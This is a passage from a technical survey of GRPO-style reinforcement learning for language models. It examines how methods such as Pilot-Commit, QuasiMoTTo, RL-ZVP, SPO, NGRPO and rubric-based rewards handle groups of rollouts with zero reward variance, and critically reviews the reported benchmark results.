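With large groups, Pilot-Commit needed 33% to 48% fewer rollouts than GRPO. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a more common group size, the reduction was about a quarter to a third for two models and close to zero for the others. At that size the pilot uses half of a prompt's rollouts, which leaves fewer that can be avoided.

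The comparison with DAPO is less fair because that baseline always samples three times as many prompts as it trains on, even when fewer would fill the batch. Zero-variance groups are less common with 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, so a version that drew replacements only when needed would probably have used much less compute.

### Stopping an agent's group partway

An agent's rollout can take 30 actions, each requiring a call to the model, so a trainer can save computation by stopping a group partway through. Zhai and Wang pause each group of eight rollouts after ten actions and compare the action sequences. For each pair, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and divide by the length of the longer one. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, or roughly one different action in ten, they stop the group and drop it from the update.

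On 100 of the household tasks described earlier, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this rule would have stopped 21 groups, of which 17 had zero variance and four were mixed. It would have missed 22 of the 39 zero-variance groups. Most of these were all-wrong groups in which the agent had failed in varied ways.

In full training runs with four random seeds, the rule reduced total time by 10.7%. Success on unseen tasks was 44.0%, compared with 41.5% for plain GRPO, but the difference varied too much between seeds to be significant. Zhai and Wang attribute the possible gain to larger gradients, since stopped groups no longer count in the average. However, their optimiser, a variant of Adam, would cancel most of that increase. They did not train a model with dynamic sampling for comparison.

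Even a perfect predictor at the tenth action would have saved only 23.1% of the generated action tokens, because the first ten actions would already have been generated. The rule's accuracy also depends on the task. When a zero-variance group was randomly paired with a mixed one, the zero-variance group had more similar openings in 91% of pairs for tasks that involve placing two objects, but in only 48%, no better than chance, for tasks that involve cooling an object.

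### Drawing rollouts that overlap less

All these methods predict the outcome of sampling. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the rollouts in a group relate to each other, so that fewer groups have zero variance.

Picture the line from 0 to 1 divided into segments, one for each possible answer, with each segment as wide as the answer's probability. Choosing a random point on the line selects an answer with the right probability. Ordinary sampling in effect chooses $G$ points independently, and several may land close together. One version of QuasiMoTTo spaces the points evenly and shifts them all by the same random amount $\Delta$:

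$$u_i = \Big(\frac{i-1}{G} + \Delta\Big) \bmod 1$$

Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere, so each rollout on its own follows the policy's exact distribution. Answers with the same opening lie next to each other on the line, so evenly spaced points tend to produce different openings. At each token, the software finds the interval that contains the point, then rescales that interval to run from 0 to 1 for the next token, so it never has to list all the answers. The rollouts can still run in parallel.

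Correlated sampling makes the earlier formula for zero-variance groups inapplicable, because that formula assumes independence. The chance of at least one correct answer in the group can now be as high as

$$\min(1,\ Gp)$$

With eight rollouts and a success rate of 12.5%, that ceiling is 100%, compared with 66% for independent sampling. At a success rate of 1%, it is 8.0%, compared with 7.7%. Correlated sampling can therefore help a lot with moderately hard problems, but it does almost nothing for problems the policy rarely solves.

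Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base on mazes and Sudoku puzzles with groups of eight rollouts. QuasiMoTTo produced fewer zero-variance groups than independent sampling and reached the same pass@1 in half the training steps. Both methods sampled the same number of rollouts per step, so QuasiMoTTo also needed half as many rollouts in total.

The test conditions favoured the method. The test used only problems that the starting model solved at least once in 32 attempts but at most 12.5% of the time, the range where even spacing helps most. The answers were also short, whereas in a long chain of reasoning, different openings may lead to the same method and the same mistake. The comparison did not include dynamic sampling.

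Correlated rollouts also slightly bias GRPO, because each rollout's baseline includes the rewards of the others, whose positions on the line depend on its own. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why a looser version, with one random point in each of $G$ equal intervals, worked better in training than exact spacing.

### The cost of skipping a hard problem

Wrongly skipping an easy problem usually does little harm, because the policy already solves it most of the time. Kim and colleagues found that 81.2% of the problems their model fully solved in one epoch stayed fully solved in the next. If the skipped problem is hard, however, training can miss the first correct answer, which GRPO needs before it can learn anything from that problem. The mistake also tends to persist, because a skipped problem produces no new rollouts to correct the prediction.

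Pilot-Commit still excludes many hard problems, although its thresholds are meant to protect them. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a full group of 64 rollouts would be mixed 96% of the time. The problem passes a pilot of 16 rollouts, which requires at least two correct answers, only 19% of the time. Another 37% of pilots produce exactly one correct answer, which the trainer discards. Drawing three times as many prompts makes up for only part of this loss. However, the problem does return in later epochs, and removing the lower threshold slightly reduced average accuracy in Kim and colleagues' tests. With a fixed budget, the rollouts saved on hopeless problems may therefore be worth more than the successes lost.

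LEEPS could neglect a whole family of hard problems, even if the policy is able to solve one of them. If the policy has failed on all of a problem's neighbours, the problem's exploration score is zero and the trainer ranks it below every candidate with a positive score. In the household tasks, most successes came between the 15th and 25th actions, so stopping a group after the tenth can cut off a success before there is any sign of it.

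Such losses may not show up in an average benchmark score. Trainers could measure them by fully sampling a small random share of the groups they would otherwise skip and counting how many contain a correct answer.

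## Can a unanimous group be given a useful non-zero advantage?

A zero-variance group has zero advantage because GRPO compares its rollouts only with each other. If the trainer instead compares them with something outside the group, such as a fixed number or the model's past record on the prompt, wrong answers get a negative advantage and correct ones a positive advantage. This needs few or no extra rollouts, and in most published tests it raised accuracy, usually by a few points and once by 45. But on a problem that the model never solves, the updates still don't, on average, push it towards a correct answer. Penalties for all-wrong groups can also make training unstable.

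### A fixed reference

The simplest rule gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is

$$A = 2r - 1$$

or twice the distance between the reward and a fixed baseline of 0.5. Nie and colleagues prove that the rule makes all-wrong groups push the policy towards a higher pass@G, which is pass@k with $k = G$. The proof ignores clipping and the KL penalty. With $q = 1 - p$ for the failure rate, it runs as follows:

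1. The average score of a wrong answer is $\nabla \log q$, which equals $-\nabla p / q$.
2. An advantage of −1 reverses the sign, so an all-wrong group moves the parameters along $\nabla p / q$ on average.
3. All-wrong groups occur with probability $q^G$, so their average contribution to training is $q^G \cdot \nabla p / q = q^{G-1}\,\nabla p$.
4. Pass@G is $1 - q^G$, and its gradient is $G\,q^{G-1}\,\nabla p$. The contribution in step 3 is therefore

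$$q^{G-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}G$$

By the same argument, all-correct groups contribute $p^{G-1}\,\nabla p$. Across all groups, the expected update is $2\,\nabla p$.

The theorem is correct, but it does not show that GRPO misses anything on average. GRPO's expected update is also a multiple of $\nabla p$. Nie and colleagues calculate a multiple of 1.425 for groups of four at a success rate of 25%, and the same calculation gives a multiple between 1.4 and 1.5 at every other success rate. GRPO's whole update comes from mixed groups, where rare successes get advantages large enough to make up for most of the zeros from unanimous groups.

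A fixed reference can also make the gradient noisier. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, it gives every rollout an advantage of +1 or −1, so the average squared advantage is 1. If the baseline were the true success rate instead, and the advantages were doubled to keep the expected update the same, successes would get +1.9 and failures −0.1, for an average squared advantage of 0.19. The fixed reference therefore multiplies the noise variance by about five if the gradients of the rollouts' log-probabilities all have about the same length.

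### Problems the model never solves

The expected contribution of all-wrong groups depends on $\nabla p$, which itself shrinks as the success rate falls. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer, then $\nabla p = p(1-p)$, and for groups of eight the contribution is:

| Success rate | Chance of an all-wrong group | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.043 |
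| 1% | 92% | 0.009 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.001 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |

Each wrong answer still gets an advantage of −1, however small the expected update. Training makes the eight sampled answers less likely, and nearly all the probability they lose goes to other wrong answers. The resulting update adds noise without a useful signal, and it can also change the model's answers to other problems. GRPO's reward term would produce no update here. The model has to learn to solve such a problem through training on other prompts or from outside guidance such as a hint.

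An experiment on a weak model fits this account. Nie and colleagues found that the +1/−1 rule left the accuracy of Qwen3.5-2B at 17.4% after 200 training steps. They attribute this to the model's near-zero success rate on most problems.

### Forty-five points with groups of four

The same rule appeared to work very well on the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Nie and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K for 200 steps and measured its accuracy on all 1,319 test problems, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. It scored 25.5% before training.

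| Group size | GRPO | +1/−1 rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% (7 seeds) | 73.8% (7 seeds) | 45.4 points |
| 8 | 81.7% (7 seeds) | 85.8% (5 seeds) | 4.1 points |

With groups of four, the worst seed with the +1/−1 rule reached 64.6% and the best with GRPO reached 30.6%, so the gap is not due to one lucky run. With groups of eight, GRPO nearly matched the +1/−1 rule. Group size alone may not explain this change, because the runs with groups of eight also accumulated gradients over more batches and limited answers to 192 tokens instead of 256.

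Most of the 45 points probably don't reflect new mathematical ability. In a second test, Nie and colleagues drew random samples on 200 of the problems and allowed up to 512 tokens per answer. The untrained model then had a pass@1 of 81.4%, not 25.5%. One model from each method scored as follows:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.4% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
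| GRPO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.0% |
| +1/−1 rule | 93.2% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

The gap between the two methods is 7.9 points here. The model already solves four fifths of these problems when sampled, so it may score 25.5% in the first test because its answers are too long or don't have the expected format. Training with the +1/−1 rule may have corrected this much faster than GRPO did. Pass@100 was only 2.2 points higher than for the untrained model and 0.4 points higher than for GRPO, the latter a difference of less than one problem in 200. Nie and colleagues likewise conclude that the rule mainly makes existing solutions easier to find.

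The +1/−1 rule's lead over GRPO did not carry over reliably to harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the rule scored 36.8% and GRPO scored 31.8% with groups of four and one run per method. With groups of eight and three seeds per method, the rule averaged 29.3% and GRPO averaged 32.3%. GRPO's three runs all scored 32% or 33%, while the rule's runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%. This wide spread is consistent with the rule's noisier gradient.

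### Scaling the advantage by uncertainty

Le and colleagues propose a less uniform rule called RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts). It leaves GRPO's advantages in mixed groups unchanged. In a zero-variance group, it gives each token its own advantage based on the entropy $H_t$ of the policy at that position:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if every answer is correct} \\ -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_k - H_t\big) & \text{if every answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

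The maximum is over all tokens in the same answer, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. The trainer treats the entropies as fixed numbers, so it does not try to raise or lower them directly. If the most uncertain token in an answer has an entropy of 2.0, the advantages are:

| Entropy of the token | In an all-correct group | In an all-wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (one option at 99%) | +0.006 | −0.194 |
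| 0.69 (two equally likely options) | +0.069 | −0.131 |
| 2.0 (the most uncertain token) | +0.200 | 0 |

The rule favours uncertain tokens because they often mark a choice between lines of reasoning. In a correct answer, it reinforces these choices more than routine text that the model would write anyway. In a wrong answer, it penalises them less, so the model can try the same line of reasoning again and perhaps complete it correctly.

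The large penalties on nearly certain tokens have little effect, because training multiplies a token's advantage by its score, which is small when the token was almost certain. For a token with a probability of 99%, the push on its own logit (the number from which the model computes the probability) is $0.01 \times 0.194$, or about 0.002. For one of two equally likely tokens, it is $0.5 \times 0.131$, or about 0.066. In this example, the rule therefore acts mainly on moderately uncertain tokens.

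*EP-GRPO* gives another reason not to penalise every token equally. Its researchers split wrong answers to MATH problems into steps and had a language model judge each step without seeing the final result. In all, 51.5% of the steps were correct. *EP-GRPO* also assigns a separate advantage to each token, based on how much the policy's log-probability for the token exceeds the reference model's:

$$s_t = \lambda\,\big(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

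In all-wrong groups, the method reverses the sign of $s_t$. It then standardises the values among tokens at a similar stage of the reasoning, so some tokens in a wrong answer get a positive advantage. The effect resembles a KL penalty, since tokens that have become more likely than average during training lose probability and the others gain it. All-correct groups have the opposite effect, reinforcing changes that training has already made. With one seed, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 18.1% with GRPO to 22.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 27.1% to 30.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method also changes mixed groups, so these gains do not measure the value of the zero-variance groups alone.

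### RL-ZVP's gains

Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with GRPO at equal numbers of rollouts and gradient steps. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | Training set | GRPO | RL-ZVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | MATH | 31.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO-Math-17k | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 20,000 NuminaMath problems | 30.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 20,000 NuminaMath problems | 48.8% | 52.0% |

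In the first two settings, RL-ZVP also beat dynamic sampling at equal numbers of gradient steps, with far fewer rollouts. Its Pass@8 was 4.6 and 4.0 points higher than GRPO's. The larger model gained more on DAPO-Math-17k, where almost 99% of groups had zero variance at the start, than on NuminaMath, where about 30% did. This would be expected if the gain came from the zero-variance groups.

The way Le and colleagues chose checkpoints makes the size of the gains less certain. They tested the models after every 16 gradient steps. For the smaller model, they reported the best of about 42 results on three of the six benchmarks, and for the larger model, the best of about 66 on five. Choosing the best score inflates the results of both methods and favours whichever has more variable scores. OlympiadBench is the only benchmark where they reported the final checkpoint for both models. RL-ZVP gained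 1.9 points there on the smaller model and 8.6 on the larger, so checkpoint selection cannot explain the whole improvement. The paper reports no repeated runs.

The ablations, in which Le and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, used the smaller model and the three benchmarks with best-checkpoint scores:

| Advantage in zero-variance groups | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RL-ZVP | 49.90% |
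| RL-ZVP in all-correct groups, zero in all-wrong ones | 47.75% |
| RL-ZVP in all-wrong groups, zero in all-correct ones | 47.25% |
| +1 if correct, −1 if wrong | 46.88% |
| $+\alpha H_t$ if correct, $-\alpha H_t$ if wrong | 46.64% |
| Zero (GRPO) | 46.79% |

Both kinds of group seem to help, and the entropy scaling seems essential. However, differences of about one point in these tests may be due to chance. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the added advantages are almost zero, yet accuracy was 47.83%, about a point above GRPO. With $\alpha = 0.05$, accuracy was 46.78%. The full method's gain of 3.1 points is larger, but 70% of it comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Le and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ using the same benchmarks.

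Setting $\alpha$ too high clearly did harm. Accuracy fell to 44.3% at $\alpha = 1$ and 40.0% at $\alpha = 10$.

### Why did +1 and −1 work in one experiment and not the other?

Training with plain advantages of +1 and −1 scored 45 points higher than GRPO in one paper and 0.09 higher in the other. The two experiments differ in several ways that could contribute to this gap.

Nie and colleagues used +1 and −1 in every group, whereas the ablation by Le and colleagues used them only in zero-variance groups and kept GRPO's advantages elsewhere. This combination weights extreme prompts heavily. With groups of eight, GRPO's expected update is about $2.5\,\nabla p$ on a very hard prompt and $1.7\,\nabla p$ on a prompt the policy solves half the time. Adding −1 in all-wrong groups raises the update on the very hard prompt to about $3.5\,\nabla p$ and barely changes the other. The very hard prompt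 then gets about twice the weight of the half-solved one, while Nie and colleagues' rule weights them equally.

The comparison also depends on group size. With the sample standard deviation, a lone success has an advantage of 1.5 in a group of four and about 2.5 in a group of eight. On very hard prompts, GRPO's expected update is therefore weaker than the fixed rule's $2\,\nabla p$ at group size four and stronger at group size eight. Larger groups are also more often mixed, so a new rule for unanimous groups would apply to fewer of them.

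The number of groups per step probably made a larger difference. The GRPO run that Nie and colleagues logged had four groups per gradient step, and 69% of groups had zero variance. If these groups were spread randomly across steps, about 23% of steps had no reward gradient. Le and colleagues used 32 groups per step, so at the same rate almost every step would have at least one mixed group. They also trained for much longer, with 172,032 rollouts in their smaller run compared with 3,200 in the log of Nie and colleagues. Nie and colleagues say that GRPO might have closed part of the gap with more training.

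The runs also differed in their type of zero-variance group. In the logged GSM8K run, 55% of all groups were all-wrong. In Le and colleagues' run on MATH, all-correct groups became more common during training. The answers in these groups had little room to improve, and rewarding them may also reduce the variety of the model's answers.

These differences make a fixed reference most promising for short runs with a few small groups per step. Neither paper varied them one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

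### Remembering how the model did before

A fixed baseline of 0.5 is far from the expected reward on very easy and very hard prompts. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, replace it with a running estimate of each prompt's expected reward. Their method, SPO, needs only one rollout per prompt in each batch, so it has no groups that could have zero variance.

For each prompt, the trainer keeps a count of successes $a$ and of failures $b$, and it shrinks both before adding a new reward $r$:

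$$a \leftarrow \rho a + r, \qquad b \leftarrow \rho b + (1 - r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The advantage is $r - \hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the estimate from before the new rollout, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The trainer then standardises the advantages across the whole batch. The factor $\rho$ lies between 0.875 and 0.96, so the estimate mostly reflects the last 8 to 25 rollouts. When the policy has changed more, $\rho$ is smaller and older rollouts count for less.

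Before standardisation, a failure has an advantage of −0.9 on a prompt with an estimated success rate of 90%, and −0.05 on one with an estimate of 5%. If the model keeps failing, the estimate falls by up to an eighth each time and the penalty shrinks towards zero. The trainer sets the first estimate from eight rollouts made before training. If all eight fail, the estimate is zero, and further failures get an advantage of zero until the first success, which gets +1. SPO therefore avoids the constant noise of a −1 penalty on unsolved problems, but it has no way to find a first solution either.

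Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and tested it on five competition sets. They measured the average accuracy of single answers and the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 answers:

| Model | Single answer | Majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | 57.1% |
| GRPO | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| SPO | 56.0% | 63.8% |

SPO did better than GRPO on majority vote on all five sets, but its gain in single-answer accuracy was only 0.3 points. The small gain is surprising because the share of GRPO's samples in zero-variance groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. If those samples held a lot of useful information, SPO should have done much better than GRPO.

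The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because SPO and GRPO differed in other ways. Each SPO batch had 2,048 different prompts with one rollout each, while each GRPO batch had 256 prompts with eight rollouts each. SPO also sampled prompts of intermediate difficulty more often. Separate tests on one competition set do show that the remembered baseline matters within SPO. Accuracy dropped sharply without it, and training was unstable at first when the baseline estimates did not start from earlier rollouts.

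Training without groups can save time for agents, whose rollouts vary widely in length, because the trainer doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout in each group. In a simulation by Xu and Ding, collecting 24 rollouts took 112 seconds without groups and 486 seconds with them. However, the faster scheme kept the first 24 of 48 rollouts to finish, which could bias training against tasks that need long solutions.

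Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, keep the groups but blend each group's mean with the average success rate over all of training:

$$b = (1-S)\,\mu_{\text{group}} + S\,\mu_{\text{global}}, \qquad S = \frac{\sigma^2/G}{\sigma^2/G + \tau^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the reward variance within prompts and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the group means between prompts. The formula gives less weight to the group mean when groups are small. If both variances are 0.12, the global success rate is 40% and groups have eight rollouts, then $S$ is 0.11. An all-wrong group gets an advantage of −0.044 and an all-correct group gets +0.067, before the trainer standardises the batch. With 16 rollouts, the all-wrong group's advantage shrinks to −0.024.

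This approach keeps no record of individual prompts. At any given time, two all-wrong groups get the same penalty, even if the model usually solves one prompt and has never solved the other. Han and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the training data by topic or difficulty, so that the running average better matches the current prompts. They report that their method outperformed GRPO by more than 11% with groups of eight.

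### Adding an imaginary success

Other methods are designed mainly to learn from all-wrong groups, which can remain common even when groups are fairly large. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that with 16 rollouts per prompt, nearly 45% of groups were all-wrong early in training and about 35% at the end.

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds one imaginary rollout with the highest possible reward when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. A group of eight wrong answers is then treated as eight 0s and one 1. The mean is 0.111 and the standard deviation is 0.314, so every wrong answer has an advantage of −0.35. In an all-correct group, the imaginary reward is the same as the others, so the advantages remain zero.

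The imaginary success also changes the advantages in mixed groups. With one correct answer out of eight, the correct answer's advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.87, and each wrong answer's advantage falls from −0.38 to −0.53. The advantages now sum to less than zero, so training pushes wrong answers down more in total than it pushes correct ones up. To keep training stable, Nan and colleagues clip negative advantages more tightly than positive ones.

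An earlier rule with a stronger penalty, PSR-NSR, gave correct answers a fixed +0.1 and wrong answers −1. In one run with this rule, training collapsed and the number of fully solved questions fell sharply.

Nan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and measured pass@k for values of $k$ from 1 to 256. On AIME 2025, their method's pass@1 was 10.9%, compared with 10.0% for both GRPO and DAPO. Pass@256 was 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for the other two, a difference of two problems out of 30. They also summarised each pass@k curve in one number, the area under the curve:

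| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.33 | 81.04 |
| Imaginary success and new clipping, without all-wrong groups | 30.54 | 84.37 |
| The same, with all-wrong groups | 31.28 | 86.09 |

All-wrong groups account for only 0.74 of the 2.95 points gained on AIME and 1.72 of the 5.05 on AMC. Most of the improvement came from the changed clipping and advantages in mixed groups. With four imaginary successes instead of one, the AIME score fell back to 28.85.

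*SLAI T-Rex-V2* reports a less successful test in operations research. Whenever no answer in a group earned a positive reward, the trainer replaced the group mean with a baseline of 0.1, so an answer with a reward of 0 had an advantage of −0.1. Between about updates 41 and 90, accuracy on held-out problems rose faster than with the ordinary group mean, but it peaked at 47.2% after 80 updates, while the ordinary method reached 50.0% after 150. By the end, answers were 2.3 times as long and entropy was three times as high.

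The 2.8-point accuracy gap could be due to chance, since numerical differences between runs led the same untrained model to score 33.9% before one run and 40.1% before the other. The rise in length and entropy is harder to attribute to chance, and it occurred with a penalty only a tenth as large as the one in the +1/−1 rule. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* kept the ordinary group mean for its final model. A penalty that shrinks during training might preserve the early gains without the later side effects, but the researchers tested only a constant one.

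## What does the model learn when a second reward breaks the tie?

Reward shaping adds finer or secondary rewards to the main one, such as partial credit, scores for intermediate steps, points from a rubric (a list of criteria), format checks and length penalties. These can give answers different totals even when all of them are right or all are wrong, so GRPO can still compare them. In these groups, the model learns only what the secondary reward measures. Credit for checked progress on hard problems raised average accuracy by about ten points in one experiment, while rewards for short answers have lowered accuracy on hard problems. Giving the secondary reward a small weight does little to limit its effect, because dividing by the standard deviation can turn a hundredth of a point into a full-sized update.

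### A hundredth of a point for brevity

Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. Seven score 1.00, and the shortest scores 1.01 because the trainer adds a small bonus for brevity. The mean is 1.00125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. A group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones would produce the same advantages, so training pushes down the seven longer correct answers as hard as if they were wrong.

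A smaller bonus would not help. If answer $i$ earns $1 + b\,x_i$, where $x_i$ is its secondary score and $b$ is the weight, subtracting the mean removes the 1 and dividing by the standard deviation removes $b$:

$$A_i = \frac{b\,x_i - b\,\bar x}{b\,\sigma_x} = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sigma_x}$$

In a mixed group, most of the standard deviation comes from differences in correctness, so the bonus stays small after normalization. With four correct and four wrong answers, a correct answer with the bonus gets an advantage of +1.01 and the other correct ones get +0.99. That gap of 0.02 compares with 3.02 in the all-correct group, so brevity counts about 150 times as much when correctness is tied. Brevity's share of the update therefore grows as the model learns to solve its training problems consistently.

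The same thing happens in all-wrong groups. In the coding reward of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a program that fails to run earns 0 and a response without code earns −0.25. If seven programs fail and the eighth response has no code, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the failing programs get +0.38 each. The model learns to include code, which may be worth learning early on, but not how to solve the problem.

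Several changes to the calculation restrain the bonus. Their effect on a real success matters too:

| Treatment | 1.01 among seven scores of 1.00 | 1 among seven scores of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.000001 to the standard deviation | +2.64 | +2.65 |
| Add 0.0001 | +2.57 | +2.64 |
| Add 0.01 | +0.66 | +2.57 |
| Add 0.1 | +0.08 | +2.03 |
| Drop groups with a standard deviation below 0.05 | dropped | +2.65 |
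| Divide by a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.4 | +0.02 | +2.19 |
| Do not divide | +0.009 | +0.875 |

Commonly used constants, such as verl's 0.000001 or the 0.0001 in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), are too small to suppress the bonus. A constant of 0.1 does suppress it, but also weakens the signal from a real success by almost a quarter.

A minimum-variance threshold works well in this example because a mixed group of eight has a standard deviation of at least 0.331 under a right-or-wrong reward. Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for such a threshold by proving that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Partial credit makes the threshold harder to set. If seven programs pass 2 of 20 tests and one passes 3, the standard deviation is only 0.017, and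 a threshold of 0.05 would discard what may be real progress.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the bonus in proportion as long as the batch contains enough mixed groups. If every group is all-correct, the batch-wide standard deviation also shrinks, and the full amplification returns. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave agents frequent extra rewards for their predictions. Training collapsed under methods that divide by the group's standard deviation, but not under PPO, RLOO or a method that divides by the batch's. In its single run, the batch-wide method reached 48.4% success, compared with 55.2% without the extra reward.

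### When the difference is noise

A judging model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, even if they are equally good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random error. If quality varies within a group with variance $v$ and the error has variance $\tau^2$, the error's expected share of the reward variance is

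$$\frac{\tau^2}{v + \tau^2}$$

If the standard deviation is 0.01 for the answers' quality and 0.02 for the judge's error, the error makes up 80% of the variance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales this mostly random signal up to the size of any other. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved results when rewards were frequent and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact.

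Keeping only the order of the scores does not solve this problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that ranks the answers and discards the sizes of the differences between their scores, on the grounds that a reward model's raw scores have no fixed meaning. Eight nearly identical answers would still get ranks from 1 to 8.

Finer rewards are safer when they add information about the main goal. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, books and music using replies from Reddit. The standard method rewards a list of titles for matching one randomly chosen reply. On the film data, this gave all eight lists the same score in 55% of groups. Checking the lists against every reply reduced that to 12.4%, because more of the good suggestions counted.

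The researchers considered rewarding each title by the share of people who had named it, but with 40 replies, a title named by one person could get the same advantage as a title named by all 40. One run with these fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, although another model trained well with them once the researchers controlled the length of its lists. They chose a simpler reward of 1 for any title that at least one person had named. This reward needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to match the validation score that the standard method reached after 2,000 steps.

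### Credit for progress in failed attempts

Partial credit is especially useful for agents, because a long task gives them many chances to fail after a good start. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on several such tasks. The model failed in 96.5% of the rollouts, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a judging model found a useful signal, such as a valid action or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts.

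TRCA (Transition-wise Rubric Credit Assignment) rewards that progress step by step. Before training, a language model writes a rubric for each type of task, with items for finding relevant evidence, completing a required operation and making an invalid action. During training, the trainer checks the items against the environment's responses without calling a judging model. Each step earns a mixture of two rewards:

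$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{basic}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{new}}$$

The basic reward adds points for evidence and completed operations and subtracts them for invalid actions. It can add points repeatedly for the same thing, such as looking at the same object again. The second reward adds points for each positive item only the first time a rollout satisfies it.

The trainer then compares steps that different rollouts took in similar situations, using the discounted sum of the rewards that followed each step. If the task is to put a heated mug on a desk, a rollout that finds and heats the mug but never places it can now earn credit for its early steps. In an all-wrong group, the rollout-level advantage stays at zero, so the entire learning signal comes from the step comparisons.

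Two of the baselines also give credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares steps from similar situations without a rubric, and GraphGPO credits steps by their position relative to successful endings. Average success rates over three seeds on household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated online shopping (WebShop) were:

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% |
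| | GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| | GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% |
| | TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| | GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| | GraphGPO | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| | TRCA | 94.5% | 83.8% |

TRCA's gain over GRPO is large, but much of it on ALFWorld seems to come from comparing individual steps, since GiGPO and GraphGPO achieve most of it without rubrics. TRCA's lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is within the variation between seeds. The rubric may help most early in training, when successes are rare. On tasks that involve placing two objects, the smaller model trained with TRCA reached 69.2% success after 3,840 rollouts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400.

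The balance between the two rewards also matters. Paying only for newly satisfied items lowered the smaller model's ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%.

### Sub-questions first, tidier reasoning later

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses different secondary rewards for problems the model mostly fails and problems it can solve. In the first stage, if fewer than half of a group's answers to a problem are correct, the trainer samples a new group with a longer prompt that asks a chain of sub-questions before the original problem. A teacher model wrote these chains before training, and the prompt does not reveal the answers.

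If a chain has $m$ sub-questions and the model answers the first $L$ correctly before its first mistake, the reward is

$$R = \frac{0.5\,L}{m} + 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}[L = m \text{ and the final answer is correct}]$$

With four sub-questions, each correct answer in sequence adds 0.125, and a correct final answer adds 0.5 if all the earlier answers were right. A group in which no rollout reaches the final answer still has reward variance if some rollouts answer more sub-questions correctly in sequence than others.

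The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 problems from DAPO's mathematics set and averaged its accuracy over four science and mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward in the first stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no sub-questions | 55.8% |
| Sub-questions in the prompt, reward only for the final answer | 57.6% |
| Separate credit for every correct sub-answer | 60.2% |
| Credit only for an unbroken sequence of correct sub-answers | 65.9% |

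Most of the gain came from the rewards, since the sub-questions alone added less than two points. Requiring an unbroken sequence probably helped by denying credit for later sub-answers that the model could guess. The methods compared use the same number of rollouts per update, but they don't sample the same number. A problem that needs sub-questions takes 16 rollouts because the trainer first samples eight on the original prompt.

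In the second stage, the model returns to the original problems. A wrong answer earns 0. For a correct one, GPT-4.1-mini labels each step of the reasoning as useful, mechanical, redundant, a needless reversal or an error. The reward is the share of useful steps, multiplied by a penalty factor for the other kinds and a mild penalty for having many steps. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, and the rewards of the correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\nu_c$, the variance of the whole group is

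$$\sigma^2 = p\,\nu_c + p(1-p)\,\mu_c^2$$

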